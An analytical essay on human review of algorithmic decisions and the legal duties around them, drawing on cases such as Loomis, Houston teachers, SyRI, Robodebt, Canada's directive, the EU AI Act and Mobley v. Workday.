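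Green would therefore require an agency to show, before it uses an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision, and to present evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public should then be able to examine the plan and reject it. This remedy is persuasive because it doesn't assume that oversight always fails. An employer or bank could also test its oversight by giving 20 reviewers the same 50 files, some with wrong scores, and counting the errors they catch. If they catch almost none, the company shouldn't be allowed to present their review as a safeguard.

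### Where review has worked

The best evidence for human review comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. A tool shows them a risk score for each report. For a while, a technical fault made some scores wrong without the workers knowing. In 2020 Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that the workers had been less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. A later study found that the tool alone would have produced a 20% gap between Black and white children in how often reports led to an investigation, and that the workers' decisions reduced it to 9%.

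Unlike the clinicians in the *JAMA* experiment, these workers had information about the case that did not come from the score, because they had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records. They also did this work every day, and the county expected them to disagree with the tool sometimes.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a recruiting study, gives more modest support. It scored how fairly shortlists treated men and women, with higher scores meaning fairer treatment. The AI's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699. When recruiters selected from those recommendations, the score rose to 0.791, and recruiters who ignored them and searched by hand reached 0.813. Selecting from the AI's list therefore removed only part of its bias. The fairest results came when recruiters looked through the AI's suggestions and then searched by hand. The simplest lesson for employers is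 to have recruiters also search outside the list.

Overruling a tool does not always improve a decision. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in recruitment, cites a study of 15 service-sector companies that used job tests. Managers who seemed to make more exceptions to the test results made worse hires on average. They may have acted on a good feeling about a candidate, which the test was meant to correct.

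A 2024 analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone helps reconcile these results. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help where people alone were better than the AI, and to hurt where the AI alone was better. Reviewers therefore seem most useful where they have information the tool lacks.

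### What makes a review real?

The strongest condition on human review is that the reviewer has independent evidence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which proposes a framework for human oversight, describes a tool that transcribes recorded job interviews and gives each applicant a fit score from 0 to 100%. A reviewer who sees only "62%" has no basis for disagreeing. The transcript isn't enough either, since it will contain any mistakes the software made with an applicant's accent, so the reviewer has to watch the recording.

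Watching recordings takes time, which the employer usually bought the tool to save. If each recording lasts 20 minutes, a recruiter can watch about 20 in a working day if they do nothing else. Staney, who has worked in recruitment for 20 years, can't remember anyone asking a recruiter to show how they reached a decision, because companies tracked only speed. An employer that wants real review has to reduce the quota. A regulator can most easily detect a sham review by comparing the number of files with the hours worked, which would have been enough on its own in the Cigna case.

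Forming a view before seeing the score also helps the reviewer. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, people followed wrong advice less often when the software made them stop and think, for instance by asking for their own answer first, than when it gave them the advice with an explanation. Participants disliked the designs that worked best, so employers shouldn't expect staff to choose them voluntarily, and a rule would have to require them. Saving the reviewer's first answer would also provide part of the record that Thornhill wants of what the human actually considered.

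A reviewer who finds an error needs the authority to act on it. Colorado's definition and the AI Act both require this authority, but formal authority does little good if managers punish people for using it. Outsiders can get some idea of whether reviewers are free to use it from how often they overrule the tool. According to Staney, Colorado's adopted rules let an employer use a decision that went against the AI output as evidence of independent review.

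How often reviewers overrule a model is easy to misread, though. Suppose a bank's model refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly. Two reviewers each look at all 1,000 files, and each overturns 50 refusals.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals corrected | 40 | 3 |
| Correct refusals overturned | 10 | 47 |
| Wrong decisions that remain | 20 | 94 |

Both reviewers overrule the model in 5% of cases, but A more than halves the errors and B nearly doubles them. A company judged only by its override rate could also tell its reviewers to overturn a few refusals a month. A rate of zero over thousands of cases is a clear warning sign, but any other figure means little until someone checks whether the overrides were right.

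A better method is to plant errors. Airport security services already insert fictional images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage to see whether screeners notice. A bank could take old files for which it knows the right answer, attach a wrong score to each, and mix them with the real ones. If officers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, the bank has good evidence that its review works, but if they catch only two, the regulator knows that the review misses most errors. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* also recommends checking whether reviewers defer to the system more for some groups than for others, which planted files could show. None of the laws described here requires this test, even though it works without an explanation of the model.

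### Does the reviewer take the blame without having control?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, a person working with an automated system can take the blame for it, which protects the company that built or bought it. Our loan officer signs the refusal, but did not choose the model, can't see how it works, and has two and a half minutes for each file.

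Colorado's statute deals with part of this worry. When someone sues for discrimination under state law over a decision that AI materially influenced, the court divides fault between the developer and the deployer according to their share in the violation. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended or advertised. The statute also voids contract clauses that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination. These rules leave responsibility with the companies that control the tool and the working conditions, but they do not stop an employer from blaming its own recruiter internally.

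Doctors face more personal risk, because patients can sue them and a medical board can take away their licence. If a hospital buys a tool and leaves doctors no time to check it, the hospital should bear most of the liability for errors that a doctor with enough time would have caught.

Blame also distorts the review. If the officer overrules the score and lends to 50 people below 580, about one in five, or 10, will default, and each default will be attributed to the officer. If the officer refuses all 50, nobody will identify the 40 who would have repaid. An officer who worries about their career will follow the score, even if the law and the bank's policy require them to use their judgement. The bank can change this by judging officers on how all their exceptions turned out compared with what the scores predicted, rather than on single defaults.

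## What must a public authority show when it relies on AI?

A bank may refuse a loan for any reason the law doesn't forbid, but a public authority has only the powers the law gives it. An official who stops someone's benefits must therefore be able to name the rule that allows this and the facts that bring the person under it. The law requires more of the state partly because the state can imprison people, and partly because they can't go elsewhere. An applicant who dislikes one bank can try another, but can't apply to a second government for unemployment benefit.

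Officials usually have to give reasons too. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the EU's own institutions to do so, and American federal agencies must normally state their grounds briefly when they deny a request. The person affected is also entitled to a fair hearing, sometimes before the decision takes effect. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that an agency can't cut off welfare payments until the recipient has had a chance to answer the evidence. A court can later review whether the authority had the power to act, followed a fair procedure, and reached a conclusion that its reasons and evidence can support, though it doesn't normally decide the case afresh.

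Courts have similar duties. Metikoš and van Domselaar explain that Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires judges to give reasons for their verdicts and disclose all relevant documents the court holds. They found no case law on how these duties apply to AI. In a Dutch pilot, a language model helps judges write criminal verdicts, and it is unclear whether the defendant may see what the model wrote.

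Courts have had to work out what all these duties require when an official relies on a score.

### A secret score at sentencing

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied this but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, which rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the scores in ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

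The company behind COMPAS treats the weights in its formula as a trade secret. Loomis argued that this violated his constitutional right to a sentence based on accurate information, because nobody could check the score. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his argument in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The court pointed out that the report listed 21 questions and answers, such as the number of earlier arrests (12), and that Loomis could have corrected any errors in them. Loomis had also seen everything the judge saw.

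The court did restrict how judges may use such scores. A score may not decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the determining factor in whether the person can safely live under supervision. The judge must name other factors that independently support the sentence. Any report containing a COMPAS score must also warn the judge of five things:

- The company has kept the weights secret.
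- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has validated it for Wisconsin.
- Its developers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

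Checking the answers is useful, but it can't show whether the software weighted them sensibly. If the formula counted the 12 arrests twice by mistake, the score would be wrong even though all 21 answers were right. The warnings don't help much either, because a judge who reads that studies have "raised questions" about a score of 8 out of 10 still doesn't know whether to treat it as a 7 or a 4.

The judges of the Supreme Court knew little more about how COMPAS worked. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides to explain it and got few answers. The court had also refused to let the company file a brief, which she called a mistake. *Algorithmic Injustice*, an article in a North Carolina law journal, argues that the court failed to protect Loomis's right to due process.

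The Wisconsin court upheld the sentence largely because the trial judge said it would have been the same without the score. That is an odd defence of using a secret score, since a court loses nothing by leaving out a score that makes no difference. If the score adds years to a sentence, the defendant should be able to test it. The best reply is that scores can also help defendants. The court approved of using them to find low-risk offenders who could avoid prison, and few defendants would object to a secret formula that kept them out of prison. A state could allow secret scores for that purpose only.

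### Teachers who could not check their scores

The Houston school district rated teachers with software from the company SAS. The software compared the growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the statewide average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in that difference. Teachers with a result below −2 were rated "well below" average. Teachers with results of −2.01 and −1.99 therefore got different ratings, although the difference between those results is not meaningful. In 2012 the district made low scores a ground for not renewing teachers' contracts and set a goal of retaining no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

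The teachers' union and several teachers sued the district. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the evidence before the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas showed that nobody outside SAS could verify a score. SAS kept its code and method secret even from the district, which never audited the results. The teachers' expert had far more access than any teacher would get and still couldn't reproduce the scores.

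Even when someone found a mistake, it was hard to correct. The software compared teachers with one another, so changing one teacher's data meant recalculating scores for the whole district. The district told teachers that this would cost too much and might change everybody else's score. The judge called the system a house of cards because a teacher could be sure of one score only by checking all of them.

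The judge followed an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. The laboratory had destroyed their urine samples, so the controllers couldn't have them retested, and a federal appeals court held that this denied them due process. A general description of the laboratory's methods wasn't enough. The Houston judge thought the teachers' argument was stronger than the controllers' in one respect, because drug tests are widely accepted, while academics vigorously dispute whether such scores measure good teaching.

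The district argued that the constitution doesn't let teachers put SAS out of business by exposing its trade secrets. The judge agreed that SAS could keep them, but ruled that an agency must give up a policy of basing such serious decisions on a secret algorithm if the policy denies people minimum due process. This is a good answer to a company's claim of secrecy because the company keeps its property and the agency that chose the product bears the consequences.

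The decision only allowed the due process claim to go to trial, and the parties settled before the trial took place. Ravitch (2017) reported that the settlement bars the district from dismissing teachers over such scores as long as the teachers can't independently test or challenge them. The American Federation of Teachers added that the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. The court also rejected the teachers' argument that the scores were too poor a measure of teaching to be rational, because the constitution lets governments use imprecise measures. The teachers had a claim only because their public contracts gave them a protected interest in their jobs, which most employees of American companies don't have.

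The Houston judge mentioned *Loomis* in a footnote as a case in which the score had not determined the outcome. The difference is real, because Houston had made low scores an official reason for dismissal. But it is still hard to see why a teacher who could lose a job should be able to check how a score was calculated when a defendant who could go to prison can't.

### A fraud detector that nobody could inspect

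The Dutch government looked for benefit and tax fraud with a system called SyRI, which linked records from different agencies. The law allowed SyRI to use 17 categories of data. The software gave people points for risk indicators and flagged those whose total passed a cut-off. Analysts then removed false positives. The authorities could keep a "risk report" on each remaining person for two years and had no duty to tell that person about it.

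Civil-society groups sued. The government replied that SyRI was only a simple decision tree that compared existing facts, but it refused to disclose the indicators because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. The Hague District Court (2020) held that it couldn't assess this description without seeing the model.

The court decided the case under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. It accepted that fraud was a serious problem and did not object to risk profiles as such. But a law that intrudes on private life must strike a fair balance, and the court couldn't tell whether this one did. People could hardly defend themselves against a risk report without knowing the indicators behind it. It was also impossible to rule out that the model linked fraud to poverty or an immigrant background. This was a particular worry because the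 government had used SyRI only in "problem districts". Analysts checked the results, but this didn't solve the problem because their final selection was secret too. According to the court's summary, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, the legislation has no binding effect.

The SyRI ruling goes further than the Houston decision because the groups didn't have to show that the system had wrongly accused anyone or cost anyone money. The secrecy itself helped to make the intrusion unjustified. The ruling is milder in another respect, because the court objected to the lack of insight into the model "or at least" the lack of other safeguards to make up for it, and it criticised the absence of an independent review before each project. A government could probably keep some indicators secret if an independent body had examined them first. That seems right, since publishing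 the indicators would mostly help people who commit fraud.

### Robodebt: easy to explain and unlawful

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a simple formula, yet it did far more damage than the hidden formulas people objected to in the cases so far. From 2015 the government compared the income that people on benefits had reported to the welfare agency with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed and the person didn't explain why, the software divided the employer's total evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had given, and demanded repayment of any benefit the person would not have received on that income. Employers didn't have to give a period more precise than the financial year.

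For example, a person might earn A$26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of the year, then lose the job and spend the other 13 on benefits with no other income. In this example, the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight, and the agency deducts 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above A$100. The real rates were different, but these keep the sums simple.

| Per fortnight | Fortnights 1–13, in work | Fortnights 14–26, on benefits |
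|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit the person received | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on actual income | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | A$50 (never claimed) | A$50 |
| Supposed overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

The person reported everything truthfully and received the right amount. The software still calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total. The scheme could also add a 10% penalty, which would bring the bill to A$6,435.

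Such a work history is ordinary. The Conversation's *Why Robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* reports that about 783,000 people were receiving Newstart, the main unemployment payment, at the start of the 2015–16 financial year. During the year, about 500,000 people started receiving it and about 325,000 stopped.

The Social Security Act based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight, so that people got help when they had no money. An annual average can't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The welfare ministry's lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the Act, according to the overview of the Royal Commission's report reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). The proposal that went to Cabinet said that no new legislation was necessary and didn't mention averaging.

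The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. Previously, an officer looked into a discrepancy and asked employers for details before claiming a debt, and the agency reviewed about 20,000 files a year. Under Robodebt it sent 20,000 letters a week, and recipients had to prove that they owed nothing. Many had to find payslips up to five years old, although the agency had told them on its website to keep payslips for six months. In the pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, partly because letters went to old addresses. The website asked some of those who did reply to confirm their employer's annual figure, and when they truthfully did so, the software averaged it and gave them a debt.

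The Robodebt notices didn't explain the debts, though one accurate sentence would have been enough: "We divided your annual income by 26 and assumed that you earned this amount every fortnight." Many people would have seen the mistake at once. But even a perfect explanation wouldn't have made the debts lawful, because the agency had no legal power to claim the money. People could find that fault without inspecting the system's inner workings.

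Individual appeals didn't stop the scheme either. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal rejected averaging in numerous cases while the government kept using it. The scheme ended only after a Federal Court ruling in 2019. By then the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023), which reports a 2020 settlement with them of A$1.2 billion. The government also reduced all debts based on averaging to zero. In September 2025 it agreed to pay victims another A$475 million, after they reopened the case because of evidence from the Royal Commission. Examining who was responsible took even longer. In March 2026, about eleven years after the scheme began, the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) published its report on six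 people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions. Under it, people would have a clear way to seek review, departments would explain in plain language how the automation works, and independent experts would be able to examine the rules and algorithms. The Commission also recommended a body with the power to audit such systems. Expert scrutiny would have worked well for Robodebt, since any lawyer who compared the averaging rule with the Act would have noticed the conflict.

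The problem continued after Robodebt, on a smaller scale. In August 2025 Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on software that cancelled the payments of jobseekers who had not met their obligations. Parliament had changed the law in 2022 to require officials to consider whether to cancel a payment, but the software kept cancelling payments automatically. It cancelled the payments of 964 people before the government paused the cancellations in 2024. As with Robodebt, the rule in the software was clear, and this one had once been lawful.

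### Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making

Canada's federal government tries to catch such problems before a system goes live. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied since 2019 to federal departments that use software to make administrative decisions or help officials make them. Before using a system, a department must fill in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the result. The answers produce a score that puts the system into one of four impact levels, and the department's duties increase with the level.

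| Level | Likely effect on people | Explanation | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | A general one for common results, for example on a website | None required |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | To people who are refused a benefit or service | None required |
| III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | As for level II | A human must intervene at set points and take the final decision |
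| IV | Very high and irreversible | As for level II | As for level III |

The government revised the directive in 2023 and specified what an explanation of a refusal must contain. The department must describe the system's role, the data and criteria the system used, and its output. It must also justify the decision, including the principal factors behind it. The latest revision took effect on 24 June 2025 and gave departments a year to make older systems meet the new requirements.

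The boundary between levels II and III matters most, because software may make the final decision below it. The scoring makes it too easy to stay below this boundary. Level III starts above 50% of the maximum score, but a department that earns at least 80% of the points for precautions, such as testing its data, has its score reduced by 15%. A system that scores 58% therefore drops to about 49% and into level II. A wrong refusal does just as much harm to the person who receives it, even if the department took excellent precautions. It would be better to let precautions reduce the paperwork without removing the requirement for a human decision.

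The directive would have helped with some of Robodebt's faults by requiring the debt notices to explain the averaging. It also requires departments to consult their lawyers from the start of a project, but the Australian officials did that and then ignored the advice. The directive is an internal government policy, not a statute, so a person can't simply sue a department for breaking it, although a court may consider a breach when it reviews a decision.

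### Are the official's reasons enough?

Canadian courts have given the clearest statement of the view that a person needs only the official's reasons. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an Iranian entrepreneur challenged the refusal of a work permit, partly because the visa officer had used Chinook, software that arranges applicants' information for officers to process in bulk. The Federal Court replied that an officer had made the decision, and that the decision was reasonable or unreasonable "whether or not artificial intelligence was used". To hold otherwise, it said, would put process above substance. (The immigration department says that Chinook contains no AI.)

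Courts read the official's reasons and the file, and if the reasons are bad, they overturn the decision even if the software was excellent. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla likewise look for accountability in the notice that an agency sends to the applicant, which is often the only public account of how it applied the rules. They want the notice to cite the decision's legal basis so that reviewers can check it. Reviewing the reasons in this way would have defeated Robodebt from the start, and it means that an applicant with a simple case doesn't have to hire a statistician.

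But the approach assumes that the official has reasons of their own. If a caseworker refuses housing support because "the system rates you as low priority", the letter justifies the refusal only as well as the rating does. Even a full page of reasoning no longer proves that a person reasoned through the decision. In July 2025 two American federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors, including invented quotations. In reply to an inquiry from Senator Chuck Grassley, they wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for one draft and a law clerk had used Perplexity for the other. The lawyers could find these errors by looking up the cases, but nobody can check a risk score of 8 that way.

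An authority can also give good reasons for a decision without revealing how it chose whom to investigate. The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to pick childcare benefit claims for closer checks, and one of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. An official who then found a missing receipt could write an accurate letter about it. Dutch citizens with missing receipts were less likely to get such a letter because officials were less likely to check their files. No court could discover this from the official's reasons, which is the best argument for opening the tool itself to scrutiny.

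How much an authority must disclose should therefore depend on what the tool did. If an official gathered independent evidence and the tool only organized the file, the official's reasons are probably enough. If the score is a ground for the decision, as in Houston, the person affected should get the data and the means to recalculate the score. If the tool selected people for investigation, a court or an independent expert should at least be able to see the indicators, even if the public can't. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach to air passenger data in *Ligue des droits humains*.

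Before it buys an AI tool, a public authority can write into the contract that courts and experts may read the code, and a judge can order the experts to keep what they see confidential. Vendors will object that nobody will build tools for governments if every defendant can read the code, and some may stay away, as seems to have happened in Houston. If no vendor accepts the terms, the authority can use a simple points table written by its own staff, which it can give to anyone who asks.

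## Which duties work without an explanation?

A regulator who can't find out why the model gave our loan applicant a score of 540 can still find out what data trained it, how often it errs and which groups it turns away. The EU's AI Act requires companies to prepare a high-risk system carefully and keep records of it. Discrimination law applies to a system's effects on different groups, however the system works inside.

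### The AI Act's chain of duties

In *Accountable AI*, Constantino (2025) counts documentation, record-keeping and accuracy among the Act's accountability measures, and argues that accountability requires both the developer and the deployer. In our example, the software company that built the scoring model must do most of the work before the bank can use it.

The company starts with risk management (Article 9). It has to look for ways the model could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, including when banks misuse it in foreseeable ways. It must reduce those risks and test the model against thresholds set beforehand. An inspector can compare the results with the thresholds without understanding how the model works. If the company decided in March that the model could wrongly refuse at most 5% of good borrowers, and measured 9% in June, the model failed. But the company chooses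 the thresholds, and if it had chosen 10%, the same model would have passed.

The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors (Article 10). The company must also examine them for bias. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, describes what can go wrong. In the 1980s a British medical school built a program to sort applications and trained it on its own past admissions. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background because the people who made the earlier decisions had. A company can also choose a bad target for the model to predict. If it defines a good employee as one who is rarely late, the model may mark down poorer people, who often live further from work. An inspector can find both faults without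 examining how the model works internally.

The technical documentation (Article 11) describes the system's design, the data, what the model optimises and how it performed in tests. The company keeps it for ten years, and the authorities can ask for it. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council extended the option of a simplified form from small and medium-sized firms to all firms with fewer than 750 employees. The number of employees is a poor guide to the harm a system can do, since a start-up with ten people can sell a tool that ranks a million applicants.

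High-risk systems must also record events automatically (Article 12). A good log would show which version of the model scored our applicant, when, and on what data, so that an investigator could run the file again. But the Act doesn't list what a credit model's log must contain, and the minimum period for keeping it is only six months, while discrimination lawsuits often take years.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the company must state the level in its instructions, but the Act sets no minimum. A single figure can also hide differences between groups. If a model is right about 92% of 800 applicants from the majority and 72% of 200 from a minority, the company can truthfully report 88%. The instructions should give figures for particular groups "when appropriate", a condition that is open to dispute.

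For credit scoring and hiring, the company then certifies its own compliance. No outsider has to check the model before banks start using it.

The public sees little of this except an entry in an EU database. The entry describes the system's purpose and inputs and outlines its logic. It normally includes the instructions for use, so a journalist could look up the system's stated accuracy. Public authorities must also register their use of a system, but banks and private employers don't have to, so an applicant they reject can't use the database to find out which tool they use.

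Providers that consider a listed system not high-risk under Article 6(3) must also register it. The European Commission wanted to drop this duty, but the final amendment kept it and shortened the entry. The provider still names the exception it relies on but no longer has to summarise its grounds. This is a loss, because the summary would have let outsiders spot a weak justification. Authorities can still request the full assessment.

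### The deployer's impact assessment

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Our bank must make this assessment, but an ordinary private employer with 500 applications does not have to.

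The bank must describe how and how often it will use the model, who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, who will oversee the model, and what the bank will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain. It sends this description to the market surveillance authority, which can later check whether the complaint procedure exists and whether the bank uses the model as described. Banks need not publish anything, although public authorities must publish a summary.

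The 2026 amendment lets deployers reuse parts of the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR already often requires. This sensibly avoids duplicate work if the reused parts address the same issues. An assessment focused on data security, for example, won't show whether the model refuses more women than men.

The postponement to December 2027 matters far more than these changes. It delays every duty described so far except registration, which in practice has nothing to apply to until the classification rules start. The exemption for older systems weakens these duties in the same way it weakens Article 86.

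If the documents aren't enough to determine whether a system violates people's fundamental rights, a body such as a national equality authority can still ask the market surveillance authority to have the system tested. Since the amendment, the body must also request the documents through the market surveillance authority, though it keeps any power under other laws to approach the company directly.

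### The four-fifths rule

The AI Act mostly requires companies to prepare properly. The main legal test of results comes from discrimination law. A hiring tool has a disparate impact if it appears to treat everyone alike but disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. EU law calls this indirect discrimination. A claimant doesn't have to prove that the employer intended the disadvantage or show how the tool works.

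American agencies adopted a simple first test in 1978. They compare each group's selection rate with the highest rate of any group, and treat a ratio below four fifths as evidence of adverse impact.

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Women | 200 | 42 | 21% |

Dividing 21 by 30 gives 0.70, so the rule flags the tool. If 48 women had been selected, the ratio would have been 0.80 and the tool would have passed. The calculation uses four numbers and doesn't require an explanation of how the tool works.

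A flag doesn't prove that the employer broke the law. The employer can still win by showing that the tool is job-related and consistent with business necessity. It can often do this without explaining the tool, by showing that people with higher scores later did better work. That evidence depends on how well the employer measures work quality, and it covers only the people the employer hired. Even then, the applicants can win if they identify another method that serves the employer's needs with less impact and the employer refuses to adopt it.

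EU law has a similar structure but no fixed ratio. An employer there must show that the tool serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

### What the ratio misses

When there are few applicants, a single selection can change the ratio a lot. If an employer selects 6 of 20 men and 4 of 20 women, the ratio is 0.67 and the rule flags the tool. Selecting one more woman raises it to 0.83. Chance could easily produce a gap like this, but in the example with 400 applicants, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 4% of the time.

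With many applicants, the rule can miss a gap that is certainly real. If a large employer selects 6,000 of 20,000 men and 5,000 of 20,000 women, the ratio is 0.83, which passes, although 1,000 more women would have been selected at the men's rate. The 1978 guidelines recognise both problems and let investigators consider statistical significance too.

The ratio is also not very informative when nearly everyone succeeds. A lender that approves 98% of men and 96% of women has a ratio of 0.98, yet it refuses women twice as often as men.

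Someone also has to choose which groups to compare. Suppose 100 white men, 100 Black men, 100 white women and 100 Black women apply, and the tool selects 30 from each of the first three groups but only 18 Black women. It selects 24% of women and 30% of men, a ratio of exactly 0.80, and comparing Black and white applicants gives the same ratio. The tool passes both tests, even though the ratio for Black women against each of the other groups is 0.60. Courts haven't always accepted comparisons that combine race and sex. In 1976 a federal court refused to let five Black women bring a combined race and sex claim against General Motors.

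Discrimination law leaves some groups unprotected. Zuiderveen Borgesius warns that AI can sort people into new classes that don't correlate with any characteristic the law protects. For example, a tool that marks down everyone who applies after midnight may be unfair to people who work late shifts, but few discrimination statutes mention them.

The tester also has to know who belongs to which group. Regulation B generally forbids American lenders to ask about race or sex except for mortgages, so analysts estimate a borrower's ethnicity from their surname and address. In the EU, the GDPR restricts the use of data on ethnicity, health and religion. The AI Act originally gave only providers of high-risk systems special permission to use such data to detect bias. Article 4a, added by the 2026 amendment, extends that permission to deployers and to other AI systems, but doesn't require anyone to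 run these tests. Those who use the sensitive data may do so only if other data, including synthetic data, won't suffice, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias.

### What outcome tests find, and whom they leave out

Outcome tests are most useful when each decision looks reasonable on its own. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined software that American hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. The software predicted future costs, and the health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same illnesses. The researchers calculated that correcting this would raise the share of Black patients among those picked from 17.7% to 46.5%. A patient who received an accurate explanation ("we expect your care to cost little") would have had no reason to suspect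 a problem.

But the tool may wrong someone who belongs to no disadvantaged group. The hiring tool that misreads two-column CVs probably does so for men and women alike, so its ratio could be 1.0 even as it discards ten years of someone's experience. A letter listing "work experience: 2 years" would help that applicant far more than any audit.

Under American law, a good overall result doesn't excuse a discriminatory step in the selection process. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency used a written test for promotions that 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed. It then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that the overall result was no defence against claims by people who had failed the test, because the law protects individuals. Such a claim must still identify a step that disadvantages a group, so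 the ruling doesn't help the applicant with the two-column CV.

### Mobley v. Workday

An individual applicant usually can't see a pattern in rejections, but Derek Mobley could because he had applied for more than 100 jobs through software from Workday, a large vendor, and got none of them. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday rather than the employers. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job whose requirements, he says, matched the work he was already doing for the same company as a contractor.

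In July 2024 the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected Workday's argument that a software vendor isn't an employer (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). Federal discrimination laws also cover an employer's agents, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated the task of rejecting applicants to Workday's tools. Judge Rita Lin imagined a vendor that secretly programs its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers wouldn't know, so without liability for agents, it seemed that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. A company that merely sells a spreadsheet is not an agent, even if an employer uses the spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

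Mobley could not explain how the software worked, but at that stage he didn't have to. The court inferred a possible disparate impact from the number of rejections, their timing and the allegation that Workday had trained its tools on biased data. It dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because knowing about a harmful effect is not the same as intending it.

The case has grown since then. In May 2025 the court provisionally let people over 40 join a collective action for age discrimination. In March 2026 Lin held that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees, according to HR Dive. In June she also allowed claims under California law because Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools from California, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. In July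 she refused to let Workday appeal the March ruling early, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age collective. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break it up and to refuse proposed classes for race, sex, age and disability that could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday contends that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined, that each employer configures the features differently, and that recruiters make the decisions. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contain no ages. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

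Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from the nearly 500 that hadn't. This proves little, because people who got the job had no reason to join the collective, so almost everyone in it will report rejection whatever the software did. A useful test would compare the selection rates of older and younger applicants at the 112 employers with those at the others.

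Workday's better argument is that nobody can show who was scored. A log would show whether each applicant was, which is a good reason to require logs and keep them for years. The size of the group also matters, because someone with three rejections can't show a pattern alone. If Workday succeeds, the collective would split into individual suits, as Mills notes in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026).

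### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, supported Mobley in 2024. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, the agency cited its own guidance on measuring the adverse impact of AI and later deleted that guidance. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws. In September 2025, the EEOC decided to close its pending disparate impact cases.

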